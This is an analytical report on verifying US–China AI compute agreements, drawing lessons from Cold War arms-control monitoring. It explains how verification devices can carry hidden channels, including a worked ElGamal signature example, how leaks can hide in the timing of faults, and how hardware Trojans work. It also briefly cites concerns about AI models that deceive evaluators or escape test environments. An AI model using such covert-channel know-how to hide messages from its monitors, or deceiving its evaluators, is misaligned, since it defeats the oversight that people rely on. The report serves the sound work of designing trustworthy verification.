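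The offer of better chips could also persuade China to accept verification. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple argue that built-in verification would make it feasible to export AI chips widely with detailed guarantees about their use. They want researchers to develop the technology in the open so that independent experts can check it for backdoors. They estimate that a three-year programme costing about $30 million could develop it far enough for industry to take over.

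In one proposed design, a chip that detects tampering would wipe its secrets and stop working, which a Chinese buyer might not like. This protects the verifier against cheating, but it also means the chip can disable itself, and a false alarm or a hidden trigger could be very expensive for the owner. Open designs would let China examine the mechanism, though it would still need to confirm that the chips it received matched those designs.

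The H200 case gives a rough idea of how Beijing might respond to such an offer. Washington offered the chips with conditions, and Beijing let in only a small share. The Fudan researchers conclude that China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" as a substitute for fair market access. But the H200 is two generations old, and its conditions gave China no information about American AI. An agreement that offered newer chips and placed equal duties on both countries would be a better offer. China would still have to believe that deliveries would continue, and the history of the H20 and H200 gives it little reason to believe that.

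The third reason is fear of AI that nobody controls. Sullivan recalled that Chinese officials had regarded this risk as somewhat abstract. But in 2026 a Chinese standards committee's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 listed risks from models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or escape from test environments. The framework is only guidance, but it asks developers to validate safety during training. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals over Mythos, an Anthropic model with unprecedented hacking abilities, had prompted quiet discussions about reviving an emergency channel.

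Of the three reasons, fear of losing control of AI makes the supplier's nationality matter least, because a government with that fear would have its own motive to make verification work. But so far Beijing has responded to the fear only with guidance and talks. A state can also respond by supervising its own companies more closely, without admitting a foreign verifier.

### Would the United States accept Chinese equipment?

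China is less likely to accept verification if the United States won't accept Chinese equipment in return, because a one-sided scheme would confirm Beijing's suspicions. The United States would probably resist a Chinese-made meter in an American data centre. According to MacCarthy, the US Defense Department and other agencies already ban Chinese AI models from government systems, and two House committees are investigating the models' security risks. Washington also campaigned to remove Huawei's equipment from its allies' telecommunications networks.

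Chinese inspectors would face similar resistance in the United States. On 8 September 2026 three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by collecting their output. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew. China called the accusation groundless. American laboratories that believe Chinese companies are stealing from them over the internet will be even less willing to let Chinese officials near the machines that hold their models.

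There is also little political support in Washington for any agreement. In May, Aalok Mehta of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told the Los Angeles Times that "almost no" American policymakers backed formal discussions with China on AI governance. The two governments have since agreed to a dialogue, but Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, VOA reported. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an AI arms control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

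### Buying chips and accepting a treaty

The purchasing record shows that Beijing will give up a great deal of computing power to avoid depending on an American supplier, but makes exceptions when Chinese chips are not good enough. The H20 case shows that American tracking proposals can provoke suspicion before any chip contains a tracking mechanism. If the Chip Security Act becomes law, the CAC will have stronger grounds for another summons than it had for the first.

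The record of Chinese suspicion toward American chips may overstate how strongly China would resist a reciprocal verification agreement, and it does not amount to a refusal of verification. A Chinese company can buy a Huawei chip instead of an H200, but China has no domestic substitute for an agreement with the United States. Buying American chips also gives China no right to inspect the United States, as a reciprocal agreement would.

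China may also resist American verification equipment more strongly than its tolerance of Nvidia chips in commercial data centres suggests. ByteDance can use American chips in its data centres while the army and the intelligence services keep them out of theirs. A verifier looking for secret training runs would want access to any site large enough to hold one, including those where the Ministry of State Security would least want American equipment.

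A better test would be a small exchange in which Chinese and American engineers each examined a monitoring device from the other country before installing it at a site in their own. Neither government is known to have proposed one.

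## Have rivals ever accepted monitoring equipment made by the other side?

Yes, the United States and the Soviet Union did so under a 1987 missile treaty. Each installed monitoring equipment at the gates of a missile plant in the other country, and each could examine the equipment it hosted. Other attempts were less successful. American seismic stations designed to monitor a nuclear test ban solved much of the technical problem, but the treaty they were meant for never came about. A US–Russian scheme for checking plutonium produced prototypes but no inspections. UN monitoring in Iraq reportedly became a cover for the kind of spying that host countries fear.

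### Seismic stations and the hidden message

To enforce a ban on underground nuclear tests, the verifier needs seismometers inside the other country, because the earth's natural noise drowns out small or muffled explosions at a distance. Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* (1989) says the stations must be 100 to 1,000 km apart. Sandia, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, built an unattended station for this purpose in less than 18 months in the late 1970s, during negotiations on further test limits.

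The host could easily fake data from an unattended station by cutting the cable and feeding in a recording of a quiet day. Sandia's station therefore combined each second of data with a secret key to calculate a short authentication word, which it sent along with the data. If someone altered the data without knowing the key, the data and the word would no longer match. The circuits were in a borehole near the seismometers and destroyed their stored authentication words if someone tried to pull the circuits out. The data travelled unencrypted, so the host could read them immediately.

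But the host could not interpret the authentication word. A string of random-looking digits might be a genuine check on the data or a coded report about something else. Gustavus Simmons, a researcher at Sandia, studied how to satisfy both sides. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, describes two ways to let the host check the whole message:

- With a single secret key, the verifier gives the host the key after each message. The host can't have it earlier, because it could then forge messages, so it has to trust the verifier until the key arrives.
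- With a pair of keys, the station encrypts with a secret key, and the host holds a matching key that can only decrypt. The host can open every message and confirm that it contains nothing extra before passing it on.

In Simmons's example of the second method, each message is a 48-bit reading followed by 16 zeros. If a host made up an encrypted message, the chance that it would decrypt to something ending in 16 zeros would be one in 65,536.

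Simmons also found a way to cheat. Suppose the station secretly has two encryption keys that both match the host's decryption key. Every reading then has two valid encrypted forms. The host decrypts either one and gets the correct reading, but the verifier can tell which key the station used. If the first key means 0 and the second means 1, each message carries one hidden bit. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. It slightly weakens the verifier's protection against forgery, because twice as many encrypted messages are now acceptable and a forger's chance of success doubles to one in 32,768.

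According to Simmons's *The history of subliminal channels* (1998), the United States was considering a scheme in 1978 that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. Just ten hidden bits can identify one silo in 1,000. According to ScienceBlogs' *Revisited* (2018), the two countries never used the scheme, though Simmons blamed its high cost rather than the flaw that allowed hidden bits.

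Digital signatures can carry much more. Many signature methods need a fresh random number each time, and a dishonest device can use a message in place of the random number. Simmons shows how this works in a method invented by Taher ElGamal. The public numbers are *p*, *w* and *k*, and the device's secret signing key is *u*, where *k* is the remainder when *w<sup>u</sup>* is divided by *p*. To sign a reading *m*, the device does the following:

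1. It picks a random number *r* and calculates *x*, the remainder when *w<sup>r</sup>* is divided by *p*.
2. It finds a number *y* such that *m* and *ux* + *ry* leave the same remainder when divided by *p* − 1.
3. It sends *m*, *x* and *y*.

The host checks that *w<sup>m</sup>* and *k<sup>x</sup>x<sup>y</sup>* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*.

If *p* = 23, *w* = 5 and *u* = 3, then *k* = 10. To report 10 megawatts and secretly send the number 7, a power meter uses 7 as *r*. This gives *x* = 17 and *y* = 13. Both sides of the host's check come to 9, so the signature passes. A receiver who knows *u* can work backwards through step 2 and recover the 7. The host can't detect the hidden message, because a meter that wasn't sending one might have picked 7 at random.

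Real signatures use very large numbers, and the hidden message can be as long as the open one. A single signature could carry a 256-bit encryption key.

The channel exists because one reading has many valid signatures. The two sides could close it by choosing a signing method that allows only one per reading. The device could still hide bits in the last digits of the readings, so the host would also want its own instrument alongside for comparison.

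The two countries never used the seismic stations to verify a comprehensive test ban. By 1989 they had not agreed on a test limit stricter than the 150 kilotons they had set in 1974, and Sandia National Laboratories attributed this partly to concerns about verification. Van der Vink and Paine think opponents of a test ban exaggerated those concerns by misrepresenting the uncertainties in American monitoring and then calling them a fatal flaw in seismic methods. If they are right, even a well-designed station could not have satisfied those opponents.

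### The X-ray machine at Votkinsk

The INF Treaty put American monitoring equipment on Soviet territory. According to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (1987), both countries had to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. But the Soviet plant at Votkinsk kept assembling the SS-25, a permitted long-range missile that closely resembled the banned SS-20. The missiles left the plant by rail in closed canisters, so the United States built CargoScan, an X-ray machine large enough for a railcar, to tell the two types apart. The agreement named only American suppliers for the machine's main parts: Bechtel, American Science and Engineering, and Varian.

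The *Memorandum of Agreement Regarding the Implementation of the Verification Provisions*, signed by the American and Soviet governments in December 1989 and reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, sets out the safeguards. It specified the machine in detail, including an X-ray beam no more than about a centimetre wide and an image in which each dot covered 7.2 millimetres. The Americans had to send an inventory at least ten days before each delivery, then provide manuals and installation drawings. Soviet officials could examine the equipment on arrival and watch the Americans install, test and operate it.

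The United States had to take equipment out of the Soviet Union if it was found at any stage to be capable of something unconnected with the inspections, even without proof that anyone had misused it. The inspectors' radios likewise could not contain parts that would let them transmit on any frequency except the agreed one.

The Soviet Union had matching rights at a former missile plant in Magna, Utah, where it could install its own television cameras and infrared sensors. Each country therefore trusted its own readings and had to examine the devices it hosted. The Soviet Union could have had an imaging machine too, but the two sides agreed to do without one at Magna as long as the Americans gave inspectors access to all missile stages above a certain size. Either side could cancel that arrangement.

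CargoScan still caused a crisis when the Americans declared it ready in February 1990 and Soviet officials disagreed. The officials objected to the storage of images on magnetic tape, the joint operating procedures and the X-ray safety rules, according to a history of the US On-Site Inspection Agency hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990) reported that they also wanted to make sure the machine photographed no more of the missile than was needed to establish the missile's dimensions. Justin Lifflander, a former American inspector, writes in The Moscow Times' *The Curious Incident of the Cat and the Missile* (2015) that they also worried about the effect of X-rays on the missile's solid fuel.

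On 1 March a railcar carrying a missile came out of the plant, and the Soviet side refused to move it into the scanner. The two sides parked it in an inspection building and watched it together for more than a week. On 9 March Soviet officials opened the canister to let the Americans look inside, then sent the missile off unscanned. Two more left the same day. The US Secretary of State, James Baker, protested to his Soviet counterpart, Eduard Shevardnadze. Experts from both capitals then spent five days at Votkinsk and agreed on changes that met the Soviet concerns without weakening the machine, which was scanning missiles by the end of March.

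These accounts come mostly from the American side, so the Soviet objections may have been stronger or weaker than they appear here, but the outcome is clear. Inspections continued during the dispute because both sides could fall back on opening the canister. They could also take the dispute to a consultative body. UNIDIR (2019), the UN's disarmament research institute, finds that the consultative bodies in US–Soviet treaties resolved many such technical problems, and that they worked best when both parties wanted to avoid a political dispute. According to Lifflander, Washington called the unscanned missiles a treaty "ambiguity" rather than a violation.

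### Plutonium behind an information barrier

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) began the Trilateral Initiative so that the agency could confirm that plutonium from dismantled warheads was not going into new ones. But the radiation an inspector would measure can reveal secrets of warhead design.

Their solution was an information barrier, which turns a secret measurement into a yes-or-no result. Suppose a container must hold at least 2 kg of plutonium of a composition typical of weapons. Detectors send their measurements to a small computer inside a shielded enclosure. The computer compares them with the agreed thresholds, shows inspectors only a green light if the container passes or a red one if it fails, and erases the data.

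An information barrier protects the host well but gives the inspector little information. A dishonest host could build a box that shows green whenever someone touches a hidden switch. The inspector can test the box on material with known properties, but a doctored box might behave correctly during the test. A Sandia researcher told R&D World that a monitoring party finds it hard to trust the result when it loses control of so much of the measurement.

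Choosing at random which devices to use and which to inspect reduces this problem. Suppose the host supplies ten identical boxes. The inspector picks one at random to measure the plutonium and takes the other nine away to dismantle. If the host has doctored one box, the inspector has a one in ten chance of using it and a nine in ten chance of taking it apart. If the host has doctored all ten, the inspector will take apart nine doctored boxes. The host keeps the box that made the measurement, in case its memory still holds secrets.

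When the verifier supplies the devices, the host chooses among them. The INF memorandum set out this procedure for the radiation detectors that American inspectors used at Soviet missile bases. The Americans had to bring three detectors, and the Soviet side chose one to buy. It then had 30 days to study that detector before saying whether inspectors could use the type. The Soviet side could also partly dismantle the other two in the inspectors' presence, and the inspectors could test them afterwards to check that they still worked. Between inspections, the detectors stayed in sealed containers in a store that neither side could open alone.

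Random selection helps only if the people who take a device apart can tell whether it has been tampered with, and random selection cannot reveal a function hidden in the original design.

The Trilateral Initiative ended in 2002 with a technical concept and a draft agreement, but neither the United States nor Russia submitted plutonium for inspection under it. Russian engineers later built a working prototype of the inspection equipment with American funding and demonstrated it in 2009. The prototype is good evidence that rivals can design such equipment together, but nobody has tested it in an inspection where one side had something to hide.

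### Iraq and the relay towers

Iraq had little choice about accepting foreign equipment. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up its weapons of mass destruction and created a Special Commission, UNSCOM, to verify compliance. UNSCOM installed cameras at Iraqi sites and later relayed the pictures by radio to Baghdad. It relied on governments, above all the United States, to lend it experts and equipment.

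In January 1999 The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported that the United States had used UNSCOM to collect intelligence. In March the Post, citing US government employees and classified documents, reported that the American technicians who built the relay stations were intelligence operatives and had hidden antennas in the structures to intercept Iraqi military communications. The newspaper said UNSCOM did not know about this.

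UNSCOM did eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, with help from several governments, to find hidden weapons. Scott Ritter, one of its chief inspectors, has described the operation in detail. The evidence for the claim about the antennas is weaker, because it comes from unnamed sources and documents the public has not seen. Richard Butler, UNSCOM's chairman, denied letting any government use the commission for its own spying, and American officials said their help had served the inspections. But Butler's denial does not rule out an operation that the Americans hid from him. His predecessor, Rolf Ekéus, said in 2002 that the United States and other countries had tried to use the inspectors for their own ends.

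The inspectors had already left Iraq when these reports appeared. They withdrew in December 1998, shortly before American and British air strikes, and the reports gave Iraq a much better argument for keeping them out. In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new commission, UNMOVIC, whose inspectors were UN employees rather than staff on loan. Its head, Hans Blix, insisted that governments could give it intelligence but get none in return. Inspectors did not go back until November 2002.

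If the report about the antennas is true, a host that examined only the cameras would have missed the hidden function, which was in the supporting equipment. The INF memorandum covered this risk better because its inventory listed cables, power supplies and lighting poles as well as sensors. An AI data centre would need a similar inventory of everything a verifier installs, including the cabinet and the power supply.

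### A data centre that serves every member

UNSCOM's equipment sent its data to an organisation in which the United States had great influence and Iraq had none. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, by contrast, gives every member state access to the raw data from its monitoring network and to the analysis by the International Data Centre in Vienna. Countries generally operate the stations on their own territory, and the stations digitally sign their data and send them to the centre. The network is running, although the treaty has never entered into force.

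This makes it matter less who made a seismometer. Unless the device has a hidden channel, its maker gets the same data as everyone else, and the host knows exactly what other countries have received. By contrast, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence sends chip data to a service that one American company runs. Seismic data is easier to share, however, because a country loses little by letting others see its earthquakes.

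### What carries over to AI data centres

| Safeguard | Earlier use | With a power meter | With an AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host examines the device and can reject it | CargoScan | Practical | Incomplete, because the chip is too complex |
| Limits on what the device can measure | CargoScan's coarse images | Practical, for example one reading a minute | Difficult, because the chip handles all the data |
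| Open data with a signature the host can check | Seismic stations | Practical | Unsuitable for raw data, which include secrets |
| Yes-or-no results | Trilateral Initiative | Rarely necessary | Valuable, but someone has to trust the barrier |
| Both sides receive the same data | Test-ban data centre | Practical | Suitable only for agreed results |
| A simpler check during disputes | Opening the canister | A second meter | Weak, because a chip's appearance does not reveal its work |

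The old safeguards work best on the simplest equipment, which is also the least informative. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) doubt that a verifier could classify a chip's work from power use and similar outside measurements if a state were trying to deceive the verifier. With a power meter they both trust, the two countries could therefore estimate roughly how much computing a site does, but they probably couldn't determine whether it is training a forbidden model.

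That requires the verifier to get evidence from closer to the chip, but the complexity of the hardware makes this difficult. Soviet officials could check CargoScan against a list of named parts, but no similar method is ready for an AI chip. Baker and colleagues list checking a scanned chip layout against its design files as an open research problem. A signed firmware update could also change what the device does long after the host has approved it, a problem the Soviet examiners hardly faced. The two sides could require joint approval for updates, much as the INF memorandum required agreement on replacement parts, but this would slow fixes for security flaws.

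Mistakes could do more harm with model weights, or parameters, than with missiles, because a rival that copies the weights has the model, whereas an X-ray image of a missile may help a rival understand it but not spare it from having to build one. A strict cap on outgoing data would protect the weights but not a short encryption key, which could escape through a subliminal channel. Even an information barrier could leak a key if the verifier could choose its own questions, because 256 yes-or-no answers could reveal a 256-bit key one bit at a time. The two governments would have to fix the questions in advance, as the Trilateral Initiative fixed its thresholds.

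An information barrier for AI would also need much more computing power than a box that compares two numbers with their thresholds. Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running parts of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, but they call this "a tall order". A trusted cluster would apply the same idea on a smaller scale.

They are more optimistic about plain physical access, which they think can often replace technology that is not ready. Inspectors could start counting chips and setting up cameras in data centres immediately. This would be the nearest equivalent to opening the canister at Votkinsk, which let the Americans see which missile was inside. But inspectors looking inside a server rack would learn only which chips it holds, not what those chips are computing.

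Governments would also need to allow time to examine each other's devices. CargoScan was one machine at one gate, and it went into regular use nearly two years after the INF Treaty took effect. If the United States and China started examinations only after signing an agreement, the agreement could run for years without the devices.

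## Can compliance be checked without trusting the chips being checked?

Compliance at declared data centres can probably be checked without trusting the AI chips there, although engineers have yet to build and test much of the equipment. Simpler devices around the chips would copy some of the data the chips exchange and measure their electricity use. A separate group of computers would then repeat part of the work to see whether the results match. Because this method doesn't rely on what a chip reports about itself, neither government would have to trust Nvidia or Huawei to make chips that report accurately.

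Baker and colleagues think such devices avoid the worst security problems of features inside the chip. States could fit them around chips already in use, and their makers could put security ahead of speed. Harack and colleagues propose a similar scheme that does the checking in a shared data centre. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026) describes a system in which no chip has to be trusted by both sides. The paper is a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

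### One training run from start to finish

Suppose China declares that 8,000 chips as fast as H100s spent 30 days training one model at the 10,000-chip site from the earlier examples. The United States wants to confirm this without seeing the model.

The declaration covers the training code, the data and a series of checkpoints, which are saved copies of the unfinished model. If the site saves one every half hour, the checkpoints divide the month into 1,440 segments. China keeps these files and gives the United States only a hash of each one, a short number calculated from the file's contents. The United States can't feasibly reconstruct a file from its hash, but any change to the file would produce a different hash. China therefore can't rewrite its records once it learns which ones the Americans want to check.

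While the chips work, network taps copy data passing between the servers. A fast link carries about 100 gigabytes a second, so the taps keep only random samples. Taps between individual chips would reveal more, but the links there carry at least ten times as much data, and engineers would have to redesign some of the data centre's most advanced hardware to add the taps. At either level, the taps are useful only if the data are unencrypted or China gives the decryption key to the computers that analyse them.

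Power sensors help to check the total. The declared run took about 8.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Each chip can do 3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations an hour at full speed, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data. If the Americans assume that the chips achieved 40% of full speed, the run explains this much work:

8.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> ÷ (3.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> × 0.4) ≈ 5.8 million chip-hours

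That matches 8,000 chips for 30 days. If the sensors show that all 10,000 chips were busy, the declaration leaves out 1.4 million chip-hours.

Much depends on the 40% efficiency figure. If Chinese engineers secretly reached 50%, they could finish the declared run in 4.6 million chip-hours and use the other 1.15 million for something else, which is a month's work for 1,600 chips. If the Americans assume 50% and the Chinese actually reach only 40%, the same 1.15 million chip-hours will look like cheating. Baker and colleagues favour assuming high efficiency, and suggest the verifier could help an honest prover reach it. They acknowledge that this would transfer technology, and Washington would be unlikely to offer that to a Chinese AI developer.

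Some evidence supports the earlier worry about meters that take readings too often. Harack and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Lagerros that readings taken 1,000 times a second can leak data from a chip even when the chip uses Confidential Computing. They consider totals over longer periods much safer.

After the run, the Americans pick 30 of the 1,440 segments at random. China brings the checkpoints from the start and end of each segment to the trusted cluster, along with the code, the data and any tap records. The cluster checks these files against the hashes. For each segment, it then loads the earlier checkpoint, repeats the half hour of training and compares the result with the later checkpoint.

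Repeating 30 segments takes 500 similar chips ten days, or 120,000 chip-hours, which is about 2% of the original job. If China had faked a tenth of the segments, the chance of catching at least one would be 1 − 0.9<sup>30</sup>, or 96%.

But random checks would probably miss a single false segment. China could present the records of two different training runs as one, so that only the segment where they meet is false. Thirty random checks would miss that segment 98% of the time. Baker and colleagues therefore want some low-compute tests run on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the model's parameters.

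China might also invent a history for a model by choosing data that lead to the result it wants. Using verifiably random starting parameters and data order would make this much harder. But a random order doesn't work when the model generates new training data as it learns, a method developers now use widely. China could also write code that copies finished parameters hidden in the data instead of training the model, so the cluster would have to check that the code has the normal structure of a training program.

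The cluster also compares the tap records with the declared code, to confirm that the chips ran the declared job and nothing else. Baker and colleagues call this an unsolved problem, so the taps can't yet do everything the scheme requires. If all the checks succeed, the cluster releases one word, "pass". It could also run an agreed safety test on the finished model and release the result in the same way.

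### Who guards the trusted cluster?

The trusted cluster would hold the model, code and data together, so China would be taking a large risk if the computers were American. Under Baker and colleagues' proposal, the United States supplies, physically secures and operates the computers, while China controls the space around them. China can block every unapproved cable, line the room with metal to stop radio signals, watch the operators' screens and search people for storage devices as they leave.

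China then doesn't need to know what is inside the American chips as long as nothing gets past its guards, and the United States can leave the walls to China as long as nobody tampers with the American computers. A bribed guard could still let something out, but China already runs that risk in its own data centres.

China could also block a "fail" result from leaving, but a missing result would be suspicious. The American computers could sign their results to prevent China from replacing a "fail" with a "pass", using a signature method that cannot carry hidden messages.

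### What can a spy learn from "pass" or "fail"?

If the cluster released one bit a day, a spy would need about 22 billion years to copy the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example, even if the verifier's computers were malicious.

Small facts, such as how much computing a training run used, would be much less safe. If the verifier could ask whether the run used more than any amount it chose, it could halve the remaining range with each question. Ten questions would narrow the answer to about a thousandth of the original range, and twenty to about a millionth.

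Harack and colleagues describe a similar danger in checks on a country's electricity grid. A verifier might submit its own estimates for comparison with the prover's secret declaration, then use the results to locate the largest users of power. The prover might also learn from the estimates how much the verifier's intelligence agencies already know.

The two sides can limit the number of questions and approve the test program in advance. If China knows exactly which test will run, it can work out the correct answer itself and compare it with the one the cluster releases. If the two match, the Americans learn only what China had agreed to reveal. But the verifier may want to keep some test questions secret so that developers cannot prepare for them, in which case China could not predict every answer.

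Malicious computers could still send a message by giving a wrong answer or none at all. Cankaya counts each deliberate fault as one leaked bit and proposes an agreed limit on faults. But the timing of a fault can reveal more. If the cluster released one result a day and could fail five times a year without arousing suspicion, there would be about 52 billion possible combinations of days, enough to convey about 36 bits. At that rate, a 256-bit encryption key would take about seven years to leak, so China could reduce the risk by changing its keys more often.

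Some rules are hard to check with a fixed program. To judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, for example, an examiner may need to choose questions based on its earlier answers. Baker and colleagues consider letting human auditors do this in physical isolation, but the auditors would remember what they saw. AI auditors' memories could be wiped afterwards, though it is unclear when AI auditors will be reliable enough for the job.

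### How the three designs differ

Baker and colleagues would let taps store samples of the traffic itself for later analysis. Harack and colleagues would install network equipment that produces hashes covering all the traffic. The evidence would then go to a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and secure together. Neither party would have access to the data inside. One centre could serve both countries, but both would have to be satisfied with all its hardware.

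Cankaya's proposal avoids the need for shared hardware by having computers from rival suppliers check one another. Each site would have an auditing area with at least three small clusters, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. All the clusters would receive the same evidence and repeat the same work. A result would leave the area only if they agreed, and no confidential data would leave the site, even in encrypted form.

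The taps in this design send out only hashes. If an American tap sits in a Chinese data centre, its hashes leave through an optical fibre, and a splitter gives China a copy of the signal. China calculates the same hashes from its own record of the traffic. Each hash has only one correct value, so the tap cannot hide a message in it without China noticing.

The tap might still hide a message in the timing or brightness of the light. China therefore receives and retransmits the signal with its own equipment, which removes such variations. Another splitter returns a copy to the American device, so the device can confirm that China has not changed the hashes. Both sides need to inspect the splitters, but the simplest type is just fused strands of glass, which an inspector can check with a microscope.

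| | Baker and colleagues | Harack and colleagues | Cankaya |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Taps, power sensors and a trusted cluster | Network devices that produce hashes, and a jointly secured data centre | Taps that send only hashes, and at least three small clusters |
| Place of checking | At the site or elsewhere | Neutral data centre | Inside the prover's site |
| Main assumption | A small amount of undeclared computing is tolerable | Inspectors can find and monitor all the relevant hardware | Each side has some simple hardware that it trusts |
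| Readiness | Substantial research still needed | A few years of serious work | Draft design, with some parts not yet built |

Keeping the evidence on site should appeal to a government that fears spying, but every site would need its own auditing area, each another place where secrets could leak. A single neutral centre would be easier to guard, but sensitive data would have to be sent there. Cankaya leaves open which arrangement governments would prefer.

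Cankaya's taps also suit running a finished model better than training one. They record traffic between a group of chips and the outside world. For a finished model that is answering users, the group could be a few hundred chips. For the training run in the example, it might have to include all 8,000, or the taps would have to record much faster links inside the group.

The forecasts of readiness are uncertain. Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install off-chip devices after perhaps several months of focused work, but they also say that the cost and difficulty of using their network scheme at scale are unknown. Cankaya's design goals are for a system that takes weeks or months to deploy and costs less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors.

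### What engineers have tested

Companies already use network taps on a large scale. Cankaya cites the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse, which used 60 commercial devices to tap and record trading traffic in Frankfurt. The basic technology works, but a stock exchange does not expect a foreign government to rebuild its taps. Amodo Design, an engineering company, is studying whether simple glass splitters work on the faster links inside AI clusters, which carry 53 to 112 billion signal pulses a second.

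Amodo has also begun testing memory wipes. The verifier fills a machine's memory with random data, then asks for samples of it to show that there is no room for anything else. Cankaya estimates that a wipe would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of chips and hours for its storage drives.

Researchers have made more progress on repeating AI calculations exactly. A 2025 system called Verde got identical results from a language model on several types of Nvidia chip by fixing the order of the arithmetic and using more precise numbers. Cankaya has since written software that imitates a chip's rounding errors, so that an ordinary processor can reproduce its output exactly. The demonstration used Qwen3 4B, a Chinese model with 4 billion parameters, far smaller than the trillion-parameter model in the example. The software is not yet optimised for speed.

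Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing its private inputs, could replace the cluster. A system called zkLLM took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) through a 13-billion-parameter model. Cankaya applies this figure to a fleet of 200,000 chips that answers 17 billion requests a day. If 100 chips spent the day proving the calculations for randomly chosen requests and found nothing wrong, the verifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of that day's requests broke the rules.

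Still, 0.028% of 17 billion is nearly 5 million requests a day. Sampling on this scale could rule out a large hidden service, but it could miss someone seeking help with a weapon, who might need only a few hundred answers.

### Where the checks could fail

A tap or sensor could itself contain a hidden function. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping the designs simple, publishing them, and taking apart a random sample of the devices. But Cankaya cites researchers who made a hardware Trojan by changing the impurities in the silicon. The Trojan adds no circuits and is almost impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Restricting what a device can send is therefore safer than relying on inspection to find everything inside it.

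That restriction protects against spying more than against sabotage. A glass splitter can only copy light, so a tap behind it cannot easily interfere with the original traffic. But Cankaya also wants devices called active wardens, which rewrite outgoing data to remove hidden messages. A warden sits in the path of the traffic, so a compromised one could cut the site off. To guard against this, Cankaya proposes having processors from rival suppliers check each other inside the warden, but nobody has yet built the hard-wired version that a treaty would probably require.

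The prover might also send data around the taps, for example by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks filters and jamming could keep such channels below a few thousand bits a second, too slow for most large AI jobs. Much smaller leaks matter in the auditing area, but that area might hold only three racks of computers, so guards could shield it more thoroughly than a whole data centre.

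Results may also fail to match even when no one has cheated. AI chips round their numbers after each step, so the order of the steps matters. If a chip kept three digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice would give 100, because each sum would round down. Adding the two 0.4s first would give 100.8, which would round up to 101. Thousands of chips working at once do not always add their numbers in the same order, and small differences can build up over half an hour of training.

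One option is to record the details that determine the order of the calculations, including the chip model, the software version and how the chips divided the work. Another is to allow small differences and look for unusual ones. Baker and colleagues report that random variation was small compared with the signs of cheating in some training experiments, but the experiments were limited. A generous tolerance would also make some cheating harder to detect.

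Even with good records, a mismatch could come from cheating, a software bug or a faulty chip. If the United States excused every mismatch as an accident, China could cheat and blame the equipment, but treating every mismatch as a violation would soon wreck the agreement through false alarms. Baker and colleagues suggest first requesting an explanation, then conducting a focused investigation, and later imposing partial penalties if necessary.

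The United States could easily supply a cluster of 500 H100s. To check an American site, China would need about 1,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950 chips to do the same arithmetic in the same time. That is less than a thousandth of Huawei's expected output for 2026, so supply should not be an obstacle. Software might be an obstacle, because American engineers would have to adapt their code to Huawei's chips, and DeepSeek's failed attempt suggests that this can be hard.

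China could instead put Nvidia chips in its cluster without trusting them. In Cankaya's version, a small Chinese-made device gives the Nvidia chips the inputs but not the answer that the American site declared. The chips have to do the calculation to produce a matching answer, and the Chinese device compares the two answers.

This would not help if the chips at the site and in the cluster had the same Trojan and made the same false calculation. China could guard against that by rerunning a few samples on Huawei chips. It could also imitate the Nvidia chips in software, but an expert told Baker and colleagues that this costs around 10,000 times as much as running the real chip, so it is practical only for very small samples.

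This equipment cannot monitor undeclared data centres, so Baker and colleagues would track chips from the factory until their destruction and use random inspections to confirm where they are. They would add satellite images, suppliers' records, intelligence and protected channels for whistleblowers. Inspectors could also compare declared buildings with their plans to look for hidden rooms, as they do at nuclear sites.

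Chips already in circulation are harder to account for, especially the hundreds of thousands that smugglers probably took into China. Baker and colleagues therefore think off-chip verification suits the early years of an agreement, when a small amount of undeclared computing might not matter much. Developers need less computing power each year to reach a given level of capability, so the same hidden chips will become more dangerous.

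## Can the two sides build a device that both trust?

The two countries could probably build a small device that both trust, but it would take years and nobody has done it. The most detailed proposal is the flexHEG, a tamper-protected processor beside each AI chip. Both governments would have to accept its design, then find evidence that the factory had followed it.

### Inside a flexHEG

Three companion reports from 2025 set out the proposal. The overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), describes a sealed enclosure that holds an AI chip, its memory and a separate chip called the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can encrypt the AI chip's data, measure its work and sign statements about that work. At the 10,000-chip site from the earlier examples, the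 guarantee processors could pool their measurements and sign a single statement that a model took less than the agreed amount of computing, without giving the exact figure. The guarantee processor's rules are software, so the two governments would also have to agree on who approves changes to them.

If someone tries to open the enclosure, a protective circuit wipes the secrets stored inside and can blow microscopic fuses to disable the AI chip. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A Chinese owner would welcome that separation, though the circuit could still be triggered by a false alarm.

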